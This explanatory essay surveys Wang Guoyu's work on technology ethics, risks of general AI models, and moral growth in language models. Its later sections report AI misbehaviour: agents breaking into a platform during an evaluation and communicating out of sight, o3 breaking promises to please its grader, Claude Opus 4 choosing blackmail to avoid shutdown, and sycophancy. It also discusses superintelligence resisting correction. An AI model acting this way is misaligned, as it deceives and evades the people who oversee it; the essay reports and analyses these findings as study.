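# Wang Guoyu on AI ethics, AI risk and the moral status of AI

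## Wang Guoyu's work and general approach to technology ethics

Wang Guoyu (王国豫) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor at the School of Philosophy of Fudan University in Shanghai. Since November 2022 she has also directed the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which Fudan runs jointly with the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body of the country's scientific societies. She works on the ethics of technology, medicine, the environment and artificial intelligence, and on the German philosophy of technology. She has written about AI mostly with others. The main texts are *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022), which is about large, adaptable AI systems; a 2025 paper on whether language models can grow morally; and recent work on AI in ethics review, including a system named Mirror. The approach in these texts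 predates today's language models, and much of it comes from Germany.

Wang earned a first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984 and a master's degree in philosophy and German at the Freie Universität Berlin in 1997. She then headed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries at Dalian University of Foreign Languages, in north-eastern China. In 2002 she moved to Dalian University of Technology, where she later led a centre for German philosophy of technology, according to Fudan University's faculty page *Wang Guoyu*. She received her doctorate in 2007 through a joint programme with the University of Stuttgart, where she was a visiting professor from 2005 to 2008. She has been at Fudan since 2016.

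She also holds many public offices. The profile *Guoyu Wang*, which Fudan University dated 2 June 2026, lists her as a member of the medical ethics subcommittee of China's National Ethics Committee and of Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance. She chairs the national steering committee for professional graduate degrees in applied ethics and sits on the supervisory committee of the National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder of research. Fudan University's undated page *Dean* also lists her as co-chair of the committee on professional and academic ethics of the China Computer Federation, an association of computer scientists. The June 2026 profile doesn't include this post, so she may have given it up. When Wang writes about ethics committees and expert advice, she has both practical knowledge of the system and a stake in it, because she takes part in it herself.

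### The German background

From 2009 to 2012 Wang held a grant from China's National Social Science Fund to study the theory of German technology ethics and the social mechanisms that put it into practice. In 2018 Wang and several co-authors published a book on the subject, *德国技术伦理的理论与作用机制* ("The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany"), which is likewise divided into theory and mechanisms. Its historical chapter begins with the post-war "economic miracle", the citizens' movements and German scientists' arguments over their own responsibility.

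The theoretical half covers three schools. Hans Sachsse and Hans Lenk built an ethics of responsibility, which concerns who must answer for what a technology does. Dieter Birnbacher is a utilitarian, who judges by consequences for well-being, and the book follows his thinking on neuroscience and human cloning. Armin Grunwald takes a procedural approach, looking for fair ways to settle conflicts over technology when people do not agree on which things are good. The book then covers five fields (nanotechnology, bioethics, information, nuclear power and ecology) and draws lessons for China from each.

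The other half, nearly as long as the part on the schools, is about institutions. It covers the German Ethics Council, the parliament's technology assessment office, the Association of German Engineers, citizens' forums, the press, campaign groups and companies. Institutions are of interest because, according to the publisher's summary, German ethicists went beyond theory and used them to turn their ideas into charters and rules.

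Technology assessment, the organised study of what a technology may do to society, is central to this system. *Technology assessment*, by the German ethics centre DRZE, lists three main uses today: advising parliaments and ministries, conducting public dialogue, and taking part directly in the design of a technology. The last is the most important here because an assessor who joins a project during development can still change the product, but after its release can mostly recommend restrictions.

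The reasoning behind early involvement owes much to David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy who described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it and changing it is expensive. TU Delft's course text *Relevance of Design for Values*, which cites Collingridge, concludes that people must state their values early enough to affect the design, and in a form that designers can use.

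Stating values early does not resolve the conflicts between them. For example, a heavier car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel, so an engineer cannot fully achieve both safety and environmental quality, though both are worthwhile aims. Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology who worked at Stuttgart and later at Darmstadt, has spent much of his career on such conflicts. In 2005 he published a paper on the methods of technology assessment and value conflicts in the Chinese journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*. Hubig (2024) gives no co-author for it in his list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen*, although it is sometimes treated as joint work with Wang. The joint work with Wang that he lists is a 2007 Chinese article on technology ethics within the framework of "socio-technical" systems, in which people, organisations and machines work as a unit.

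The titles of Hubig's publications give a fair idea of the philosophy Wang encountered in Stuttgart. Several describe technology ethics as a "provisional morality". The phrase goes back to Descartes and means rules that are good enough to act on while the final foundations are missing, and that remain open to revision. Other titles refer to "dissent management", meaning ways of acting decently together when disagreement persists. A 1997 paper Hubig wrote with Hans Poser and others has a subtitle about why an ethics of technology cannot become a technology of ethics. That claim bears on Wang's current work on AI for ethics review, but it is Hubig's, and nothing in their joint 2007 article commits Wang to it.

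Wang's own work retains the more modest ideas that ethics belongs inside the development of a technology, that values will conflict there, and that somebody has to build institutions in which people can work out the conflicts. These ideas are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power. A power station has one purpose, and its assessors can list most of what could go wrong before construction begins. The builders of a general-purpose model do not know what people will use it for, so the moment at which values "can still make a difference" is harder to find and may come more than once.

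Wang still has close ties to Germany. A December 2025 notice for her lecture on "feasible pathways for moral enhancement in AI" at UESTC, a university in Chengdu, introduces her as a guest professor at Stuttgart. She also sits on the advisory board of the German yearbook for the philosophy of technology, which Hubig has co-edited for years with Alfred Nordmann. With Nordmann and the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, she is an editor of a collection in English, *AI Ethics: A Cross-Cultural Dialogue*. In June 2026 Fudan still listed the book as in press with Springer. A bookseller's page for *AI Ethics* (2026) gives 29 July 2026 as the hardback's publication date and describes self-contained chapters on the ethics, epistemology, governance and policy of AI. Wang's only documented role in the book is as an editor, so its contributors' chapters are not evidence of her own views.

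### Values in things, and who counts as a moral agent

In English-language work, building ethical values into a technology while it is still being designed is called value-sensitive design. The method assumes that technologies are "value-laden", meaning that they favour some ways of living over others, whether or not anyone meant them to. Wildt and Schweizer describe three kinds of investigation. A conceptual investigation identifies the people whom the technology will affect and the values at stake for them. A technical one looks for design options that serve those values or ease the conflicts between them. An empirical one studies the actual people and setting. For a hospital's software, designers would name privacy and speed of treatment as values, compare ways to store records, and then watch what nurses do with the result. Value-sensitive design and technology assessment have grown close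 enough that van de Poel's chapter *Design for values* (2024) appears in a handbook of technology assessment.

Things that carry values are not necessarily moral actors. A speed bump near a school carries a value in the sense that it makes drivers slow down, but when it damages an ambulance, people blame whoever put it there, not the bump. Van de Poel and Kroes (2006) noted in *Technology and Normativity* that the moral agency of technical artefacts was drawing increasing attention. Those who defend some form of it deny that artefacts are merely passive means to human ends.

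A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it is also an agent. A healthy adult is both, a speed bump is neither, and a newborn child is only a patient, because we have strong duties to it but cannot blame it for anything. Moral status covers both agency and patiency, and a machine could have one without the other. Someone might hold that an AI system acts well or badly in a full sense but has no interests that anyone could injure, or that it can suffer but is not responsible for anything it does. Evidence that a system gives good moral advice is at most evidence that it is an agent, and does not help show whether it is a patient. The 2025 paper on moral growth, which Wang wrote with several colleagues, directly raises the question of agency.

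### The ethical order of the digital world

Value-sensitive design places responsibility mainly on designers. In 2021, Wang shifted some of it to everyone else in *Constructing Ethical Order of Digital World*, an article with the computer scientist Mei Hong that Fudan University lists among her publications. Wang and Mei start from the claim that a digital world is emerging in parallel with the real one. They argue that numbers have always shaped how people see the world and themselves, and that digitisation takes this further by extending what people can know, raising productivity and changing how they think and behave. In their account, ethical problems arise because digital people and things are virtual and detached from the local settings in which people ordinarily know whom they are dealing with and which rules apply.

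Wang and Mei identify three approaches that ethicists and policymakers already take. One is to criticize "dataism", a term that Yuval Noah Harari popularized in *Homo Deus*. A dataist sees the whole world as flows of data and judges the worth of everything, including people, by what it adds to those flows. Critics answer that a person is more than the sum of their records. This criticism may change how people think about a scoring system, but it does not stop the system from operating.

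Another path is to build ethics into algorithms and physical objects. Philosophers of technology call this "moralising" or "materialising", and a standard example is the speed bump. Similarly, software can keep personal data private by default, which protects people who never think about privacy. Value-sensitive design belongs to this approach.

The remaining path is responsible innovation through law and policy. Responsible innovation means steering research and new products towards acceptable ends while they are being developed, with the public taking part. In the framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013, innovators should anticipate effects, reflect on their own aims and assumptions, include outsiders in the discussion, and change course in response to what they learn. Responsible innovation is broader than value-sensitive design because it also allows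 for the conclusion that a product should not be made at all, even if its design reflects the team's values.

Wang and Mei argue that an ethical order for the digital world needs a public that can take part in digital change and in governing it. They recommend that China put as much effort into developing the public's digital abilities as it puts into digital infrastructure, which is a strong recommendation given how much China spends on networks and data centres.

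The proposal fills a gap, because on the existing paths critics, designers and regulators act on behalf of users, who appear mainly as people to protect. A patient who knows that a risk score came from a model, and that models can be wrong about people like her, can ask her doctor a useful question. But users also need access. Even the best-informed borrower in Shanghai cannot inspect a bank's scoring model unless the bank opens it or a law requires it to, so the proposal depends on the legal path at least as much as it adds to it. "Improve the public" could also become a reason to ask less of companies. The abilities users need have also changed since 2021. Chatbots are easy to use, but it is hard to know when to distrust a fluent answer, and digital training that only covers how to operate the tools would not teach this.

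### Three levels of ethical governance

If designers, lawmakers and the public all have a part in governance, the term needs clarifying, which Wang attempted two years later in a sole-authored paper. In *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, Wang (2023) notes that people use the phrase "ethical governance of science and technology" to mean different things. A project on reforming China's national system of science governance supported the paper, so the question was also practical. Wang's word for "level", *jingjie*, also suggests a stage of attainment, and each level is more ambitious than the one before.

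At the lowest level, ethical problems are the object of governance, and the authorities respond when something at the frontier of research violates ethics. At the middle level, ethics is the instrument of governance, and its norms limit what researchers may do. At the highest level, ethics is the standard for governance itself. Both the process and the purpose of governing must be responsible, accord with human well-being, and be open to moral justification. Wang calls this good governance.

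The following example, which is not Wang's own, shows how the levels differ. A hospital buys an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Staff notice that it ranks elderly patients too low. When the hospital investigates and has the fault repaired, it is governing an ethical problem. Next, the hospital adopts rules that no such system goes into use without a test for unfair ranking and that a doctor may always overrule it. Ethical norms now govern the technology. Finally, someone asks who wrote the rules, whether any patients had a say, whether the rules help the sick or mainly shield the hospital from complaints, and whether the hospital could defend them openly to a family whose father waited too long. The arrangement could fail at this level even if the system passed every required test.

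The highest level is the most distinctive part of the scheme because it lets one criticise ethics review itself on ethical grounds. A country can have ethics committees in every university and still govern badly through them. This is a useful standard for Wang, a member of several such bodies, to have written down.

The scheme is weaker on timing. Governance that begins with a violation comes too late for irreversible harm, so binding norms would have to prevent such harm from a dangerous technology in advance. But a committee can only write norms against dangers it has thought of, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The three criteria of good governance also do not settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose the hospital's system saves more lives than the doctors did, but no one can explain its rankings to the families. Well-being is a reason to keep the system, while the demand for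 justification is a reason at least to hesitate. Hubig worked on this kind of value conflict.

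## What risks Wang sees in general-purpose AI models

Wang's fullest account of AI risk is *Ethics and governance of general models*, which appeared in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* in September 2022, about two months before the release of ChatGPT. Teng Yan is the first author and Wang Guoyu the corresponding author. Teng and the third author, Wang Yingchun, work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped fund the paper and builds its own general model, Intern. Teng has a doctorate from Delft and also works on the ethics of technology, so the paper's philosophy should not be credited to Wang Guoyu alone.

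A general model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Previously, developers built a separate model for each task. Each model needed its own data and performed poorly on anything new. A general model needs one very large round of training and then only a little extra data for each use. By February 2022, more than 320 apps used GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020.

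### Emergence and homogenization

Teng and colleagues trace most of the risks to two properties, emergence and homogenization, which they take from a 2021 Stanford report on foundation models. Emergence means that a model's abilities arise during training rather than being built one by one, and some of them surprise the people who trained it. These abilities can appear suddenly, so that a larger model can do something that smaller versions could not do at all. They cite the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who says that such jumps may bring new risks as well as new abilities.

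Homogenization means that AI systems increasingly resemble one another. Developers use the same kind of network, the transformer, for text, images, video and protein structures, and build many products on the same few models. A defect in a base model then passes into everything built on it. The authors use a Chinese saying for this, roughly "when one prospers, all prosper; when one suffers, all suffer".

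The two properties are worse together than either is alone, because testers can hardly look for a defect they don't know is possible, and by the time someone runs into it, the defect may already be in hundreds of products.

### Algorithms, data and computing power

Emergence in the algorithm makes a model hard to predict and explain, so people cannot be sure when to rely on it. The authors illustrate rare events with a traffic light. Driving on green is almost always safe, but not when a car on the crossing road runs its red light. A system that has only learned to go on green will hit that car. They complain that most developers sum up safety in one overall score, which can look excellent while leaving out such cases.

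The other worry is deliberate attacks. In 2015 Google researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image model identified the animal, with high confidence, as a gibbon. In 2021 OpenAI researchers put a label reading "ipod" on a green apple, and what was then the company's latest vision model gave a 99.7% probability that the object was an iPod. The paper also reports, as a sign of progress, that Intern recognised flower species with 99.7% accuracy from two training samples. The two figures measure different things, but a user can learn little from either about the mistakes that remain.

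Such attacks work because a model fits a huge set of parameters that link images to labels, and some of those links are unreliable in ways that nobody can see. People instead recognise a panda by features they can name, such as its black ears and the rings around its eyes. The authors see a deeper cause in a model's inability to tell true information from false. That explains a chatbot's invented fact better than it explains the panda, since the altered photograph contained no false statement. It also fits the apple better, because the model gave a false label more weight than the fruit. Such mistakes are harmless in a game of chess but can do harm in medical diagnosis, criminal justice or driving.

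Training data introduce prejudice and personal information into models. Following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the authors distinguish systemic bias, which comes from history and institutions, from statistical bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples, and from human bias, the errors in decision-makers' thinking. When OpenAI tested its vision model on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals and women as nannies. Text and images from the internet also contain names, addresses and medical details, which a model can leak and criminals can use for fraud or forgery. In a 2019 survey, 96% of published deepfakes were pornography, and nearly all the victims were women. Homogenization also makes the legal problems worse, because if a base model used private data unlawfully, every product built on it inherits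 the problem.

Computing power requires energy. The authors cite an estimate that a single training run of a model based on BERT, a Google language model, emitted about as much carbon as a flight across the United States, and that most companies used more energy to run their models than to train them. The authors treat this as a question of justice, because rich countries get most of the benefit while poorer ones suffer most from a warming climate, and because later generations, whom the paper mentions only here, will bear part of the harm. They mention an "arms race" among developers only as a cause of environmental damage.

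### The model as a mirror

Much of this list was widely accepted by 2022. The paper is more distinctive on technological mediation, the idea that a technology shapes how people perceive the world and act in it. The paper uses the American philosopher Don Ihde's 1990 scheme of four relations between people, technology and the world.

| Relation | Form | Example | How people meet the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
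| Embodiment | (human–technology) → world | glasses | They perceive through it, as if it were part of the body |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology–world) | instrument panel | They read the state of the world from it |
| Alterity | human → technology (–world) | artificial intelligence | They deal with it as something like another being |
| Background | human → (technology/world) | heating | They notice it only when it fails |

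For general models, the authors replace Ihde's "technology" with the model and its data, which gives a "human–model (data)–world" relation. They first apply the hermeneutic relation, in which a person reads a model's answer as a picture of the world, but the picture comes from patterns in the training data. If "jam" often follows "bread and" in the data, the model will suggest "jam". If most of what the data contain about Black people is negative or stereotyped, the model will reproduce that too, because it extracts patterns without evaluating them. The authors call this the mirror effect.

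The mirror is also incomplete, because someone chose the datasets, selection standards and definitions of key concepts, and each choice changes the result. The paper cites Hubig's 2005 article on value conflicts for this point and lists Wang as the article's co-author.

According to Teng and colleagues, the mirror effect threatens fairness, freedom and human dignity. They do not explain how, but an example suggests a possible link. Suppose an employer consults a model that associates an applicant's ethnic group with crime. The result is unfair because an equally good applicant from another group gets a better score. It restricts her freedom because it closes off a job for reasons she could not influence. It offends her dignity because the employer judges her by what strangers wrote about people like her instead of asking her. The employer is not excused because the model only repeats what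 people wrote. In discussing privacy, Teng and colleagues also say that leaks of personal data directly injure dignity. In both places they mean the dignity of the people affected, and they do not ask whether a model could have moral status.

The authors also apply Ihde's concept of embodiment. They argue that a person can think and write with a model as an extension of the body only as far as the technology is transparent. By transparent they mean explainable, so that people can follow how the model gets from input to output. Ihde calls glasses transparent because the wearer looks through them and forgets them, without needing to understand optics. A fluent chatbot can be transparent in Ihde's sense but opaque in the authors' sense, and users then stop noticing the tool just where they ought to check it. The argument would be stronger if the authors distinguished the two meanings.

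The analysis of general models leaves out alterity, even though AI is the paper's own example of it. That was understandable in 2022, when most people encountered these models inside other software. Now that people confide in chatbots and hand whole tasks to AI agents, alterity looks like the relation that most needs study.

### Does the mirror argument call for more human control?

The authors conclude that people must play a larger part "in the loop", the process by which a model's output leads to a decision. Their reasons are that the model reflects its training data rather than the world exactly as it is, and that people cannot yet fully understand or trust how it makes predictions.

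This also depends on people being able to see and correct what the mirror distorts. Sometimes they can, as anyone can see that the apple is an apple. But a judge who receives a risk score for a defendant has nothing comparable to look at, and if nobody can explain the score, she can only accept or ignore it. The paper's theory adds to the difficulty, because people who know the world largely through models have less independent knowledge to check them against. Reviewers may also share the prejudices in the data, which came from people. And someone who checks one decision at a time will not notice that a model rejects one group twice as often as another, because finding that out requires counting thousands of cases.

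The comparison of a model to a mirror also has a weakness, because a model does more than reflect its data if abilities emerge that no one expected. The two ideas are compatible if the facts and prejudices come from the data and the skill in combining them arises in training. Still, the comparison suits the models of 2022 better than current ones, which developers also train by rewarding success at tasks, and which can prove new theorems. Some of the current models' faults come from what the training rewarded, so cleaner data will not remove them.

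So the argument supports human work at particular points rather than a person at the end of every process. This work includes choosing the data, defining terms like "offensive" or "high risk", comparing results across groups, and keeping some access to the facts that doesn't depend on the model. The people doing it also need certain powers. In a booklet of May 2026, Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang, two of Wang's colleagues at Fudan, write that people must be able to understand the grounds of a judgement, object to it or stop the process, and trace who is responsible. The 2022 paper discusses understanding a good deal and the power to stop a process much less.

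### What is wrong with existing safeguards

In 2022, developers tried to keep models from reproducing the flaws in their training data, either by cleaning the data before training or by fine-tuning the trained model on a small set of texts chosen for the values they express. To clean the data, many relied on Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for "toxicity", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. DeepMind, for example, removed texts from a model's training data if the tool had marked them as toxic.

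The scores are based on volunteers' ratings. If six out of ten volunteers call a comment toxic, it scores 0.6, which the tool's makers interpret as a 60% probability that people will find it harmful. Teng and colleagues object that the score does not measure how harmful the comment is. Suppose that six of ten volunteers object to a mild swear word, while only three recognise a veiled death threat. The swear word scores 0.6 and the threat 0.3, so a filter that removes everything above 0.5 will delete the swear word and keep the threat.

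The choice of raters also matters, because what offends people depends on their experience, their culture and the context. An insult that only one minority understands will score 0.1 if one rater in ten belongs to that minority. The paper therefore recommends more diverse raters and a scale with degrees of harm, based on ethical theory as well as vote counts. The proposal is sensible, but someone will still have to decide how to rank the harms, because ethicists disagree about, for instance, whether a serious threat to one person is worse than a mild insult to a million.

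The authors' general complaint is about what they call the long-tail effect, where a model may serve the most common needs well and meet every benchmark, yet remain risky for people with unusual needs. The traffic light example shows the same problem with unusual events.

Companies also controlled who could use their models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and reviewed every proposed use of the early GPT-3. The authors accept that such measures reduce risk, but they object to a developer having sole power to judge the ethics of other people's uses, because this concentration of power makes the review less effective and increases the risk to users. They do not explain how, but one plausible explanation is that a company that earns money from the uses it approves has a reason to approve them, and a user it wrongly turns down has nowhere to appeal.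 The objection applies equally to a laboratory like the one where two of the authors work.

To address these complaints, they recommend ethics committees drawn from several disciplines, with transparent rules, a fair division of the power to judge, and third-party review. They want ethics to be part of the whole process, including training for researchers and users and better tools at every stage of development. They also want developers to try value-sensitive design and responsible innovation on general models, and to consider how a model regulates people as well as how people regulate the model.

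The authors do not say who may stop a release or what finding would be enough to stop it. If the outside committee can only advise, the developer still decides alone, which is the arrangement the authors criticise.

### Sorting risks by duration and scope

Wang returned to the subject with Shi Jincheng and Wang Yingchun in *ESG视角下人工智能大模型风险识别与治理模型* ("A model for identifying and governing the risks of large AI models from an ESG perspective") (Shi, Wang and Wang, 2024). They examine the benefits and typical risks of large models under the environmental, social and governance (ESG) headings that investors use to assess a company's conduct beyond its profits. They argue that governing the risks requires both technical measures and new institutions.

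The main advance on the 2022 paper is that the response now varies with the risk. Shi and colleagues classify risks by how long their effects last and how widely they spread, and propose four strategies: release (letting a use go ahead freely), control, pilot (trying it on a limited scale first) and iterate. This gives regulators more specific guidance than a general call for ethics throughout the process. But the classification leaves out how likely the harm is and how severe it is for each person affected, which a regulator would also want to know. A faulty diagnosis that kills one patient is as narrow in scope as one that causes a needless second appointment. The 2022 paper similarly criticized toxicity scores for ignoring severity.

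### Superintelligence and loss of control

Nearly all the risks on the 2022 list concern a model's output or the resources needed to run it, and most of the harm arises when people believe or misuse the output. The agents of 2026 also act by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The idea of emergence allows for such unexpected behavior, but cleaning data and reviewing proposed uses would do little to contain it.

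Some researchers argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might pursue aims that nobody intended and resist correction, and that humanity might permanently lose control or even die out. Wang does not assess these arguments in the texts examined. The "black swan" events in the 2022 paper are rare situations that a model handles badly, like the car that runs a red light, and have nothing to do with human extinction. The closest link is that the 2024 paper cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, which is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Neither the citation nor Wang's silence on the arguments shows whether she thinks the danger is serious.

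Others at the institute Wang directs have written about superintelligence at length. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng reviewed possible responses to its risks in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025). One is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang notes that critics often consider it too idealistic.

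Wang's institute and another Fudan centre later published a longer report for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang and colleagues, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The report's conclusion cites Wang's 2023 paper on the three levels of ethical governance, but she is not among its twelve writers or eleven advisers, so its proposals cannot be attributed to her.

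Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary risk management, which identifies, quantifies and then governs dangers, will fail for superintelligence because such a system would change how people live and what kind of beings they are. They call this "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place in shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to the nation. They see a close relationship with an AI as a new space of this kind, and the danger as growing inside it. Their example is an American man who killed himself after becoming emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued the company over his death.

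As a remedy, they propose a contract between people and machines. An AI that meets an ethical conflict it cannot resolve would have to suspend its action and refer the matter to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. To detect such conflicts, the system would compare its own prediction errors with those of a reference model and call for a review when the accumulated difference grew too large. But because this method relies on prediction errors, it may miss familiar forms of cruelty that the model predicts well.

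The plan is also unclear about who makes the final decision. The committee is supposed to leave it to humans, but when the parties revise the contract, a superintelligence would have a vote equal to a person's. Yang and colleagues defend the equal vote by arguing that without it the contract would be a mere command, which people would be too weak to enforce against a superintelligence. But if people are that weak, they could not enforce the committee's rulings either.

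## Whether a language model can grow morally

In *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), Wang Guoyu, Wang Wei, Cao Yiqin and several co-authors observe that language models have become noticeably better at moral questions. They ask how philosophy should understand this improvement, and whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method they credit with much of it, can fully align a model with human values. They conclude that RLHF can't, at least as developers now use it. They base their argument on a comparison with the American pragmatist John Dewey's account of how people develop morally.

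### How human feedback changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. At this point it will continue almost anything, including a racist joke, because it has learned what people write rather than what they approve of. Developers then usually train it on sample answers written by people, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model to predict the raters' preferences.

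The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score if the language model differs too much from its earlier version. Without the penalty, it tends to produce strange answers that score well but nobody would want.

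Machine ethics researchers used to be divided between those who wanted to program moral principles into machines and those who wanted machines to learn morality from examples. Lazar (2024) points out in *Frontier AI Ethics* that RLHF combines the two approaches, because developers write explicit instructions for the evaluators, and the model learns them only through the rewards.

The model therefore learns from raters' approval, and raters can be mistaken. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, training strengthens the wrong answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) describes one known result, sycophancy, in which models give answers that appeal to evaluators at the expense of the truth.

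### Dewey's account of moral growth

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described morality as something people get better at by dealing with problems, not a list of rules they come to know. A small child has impulses, such as grabbing or hitting, and learns what they mean from how other people respond. Over time these responses shape the impulses into habits. By habit Dewey meant an acquired readiness to act, which also affects what a person notices and feels. Someone with a habit of honesty often doesn't consider the lie that another person would have to resist. Habits come from the surrounding society, so they also carry its prejudices.

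Sometimes habits fail or conflict. Suppose a nurse is used to being both truthful and kind, and a dying man asks her a question his family has begged her not to answer. She can't rely on habit, so she has to work out what is at stake, imagine how each possible reply would go (Dewey called this "dramatic rehearsal"), choose one and see what happens. What she learns may change her habits, and Dewey called this process inquiry. Character is the way a person's habits work together, so what she learned from the dying man also affects how she treats her own children. Dewey held that growth has no final stage, and that a person with decent habits who can no longer revise them has stopped growing.

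Wang and colleagues arrange this as a sequence from impulse to habit to character. Dewey's own order was less simple. He thought impulses come first in a child's life but get their meaning from the habits that adults already have when the child is born. This fits a language model rather well, since a newly trained model has no raw impulses of its own and starts from the recorded habits of millions of writers.

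### The beating experiment

RLHF resembles Dewey's account because both involve learning from experience with the help of other people's reactions. A model gives an answer, people approve or disapprove, and after many rounds the model has a stable tendency that one could call a habit.

The authors also ran what they call a "beating experiment", named for its basic case, on models of various sizes from OpenAI's GPT series. It covers basic moral cognition, judgement in moral dilemmas, and moral behaviour. To use examples that are not the authors' own, a question about cognition might be whether it is wrong to beat a stranger, a dilemma might be whether a guard may beat a prisoner to find out where a bomb is, and a test of behaviour might be whether the model will help a user plan a beating. According to the paper's abstract, the moral competence of the GPT series improved significantly, and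 Dewey's theory can explain this.

The experiment offers some evidence for the comparison, but its results could have other explanations. Successive GPT models differ in size and training data as well as in human feedback, and a larger model may do better because it understands the questions better. Lazar also asks whether models would show less moral skill without moral fine-tuning. A more direct test would compare one model before and after RLHF on cases unlike any that the raters had seen.

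Dilemmas also make it harder to say what counts as improvement. The 2025 paper cites Judith Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram, but only by causing another person's death. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found that as ChatGPT became more capable, its answers to the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became decisively more utilitarian, giving more weight to the total outcome. A utilitarian would call this growth, but someone who believes that killing one person to save five is wrong would call it decline. Dewey's theory partly avoids this disagreement because it focuses less on the verdict than on how someone reached it and whether they can revise it, but a test that scores only verdicts can't measure either of these.

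Wang and colleagues were right to examine behaviour separately from judgement. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 with harmless taboo acts that most people strongly condemn. GPT-5 often condemned questionable acts and then helped the user with them. A person who did this would seem to have good opinions but weak character. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and argue that most rely too heavily on whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully selected scenarios. That is a weak test for a model that will advise people or act for them in situations researchers haven't chosen.

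### Why the models stop short of character

The authors conclude that RLHF has not brought models to the stage Dewey called character, "possibly due to their lack of self-consciousness". They then describe this lack as a fundamental difference between people and language models, which is a much firmer claim.

Self-consciousness might matter because it lets the nurse recognise her habit of telling the truth as her own, ask whether she wants to keep it, and feel responsible for what it did to the family. But a language model also lacks other things that Dewey's account requires. Developers decide when it will learn, which cases it will learn from and which answers count as better. Its parameters usually stay fixed after release, so it doesn't learn from a conversation that goes badly unless the developers collect it and train the model again. The model could therefore fall short because it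 doesn't control its own learning. This matters in practice because engineers could try to give a model lasting memory and continuous learning, but nobody knows how to give it self-consciousness or how to tell whether it has any. A test of moral answers can show that a model falls short, but not which of these explanations is correct.

Recent work also suggests that some kinds of self-knowledge would not help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that can reason about their own training, and in particular about the grader, the automated process that scores their output. They asked whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects the grader to reward it. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these motives when the grader rewards what the developers want, because both lead to the same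 behaviour.

The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

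| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks either very honest or very dishonest, depending on which it believes will score well. The gap between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In Dewey's terms, the model has acquired a strong habit of pleasing the grader, and its apparent honesty depends on that habit. This result supports the authors' doubts about character better than the beating experiment does, because it shows that good answers can conceal such a habit.

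It does not directly show that RLHF has this effect. The o3 run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, whereas the models people use have had both. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting, so a model might look for a grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. But the results do show that more reward training can make a model worse in a way that its scores don't reveal.

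### Training that carries over to new situations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that moral training can affect a model's behaviour outside the cases it covers, which suggests that models can learn more than narrow habits. They tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An earlier model, Opus 4, chose blackmail in up to 96% of cases, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen it in this test.

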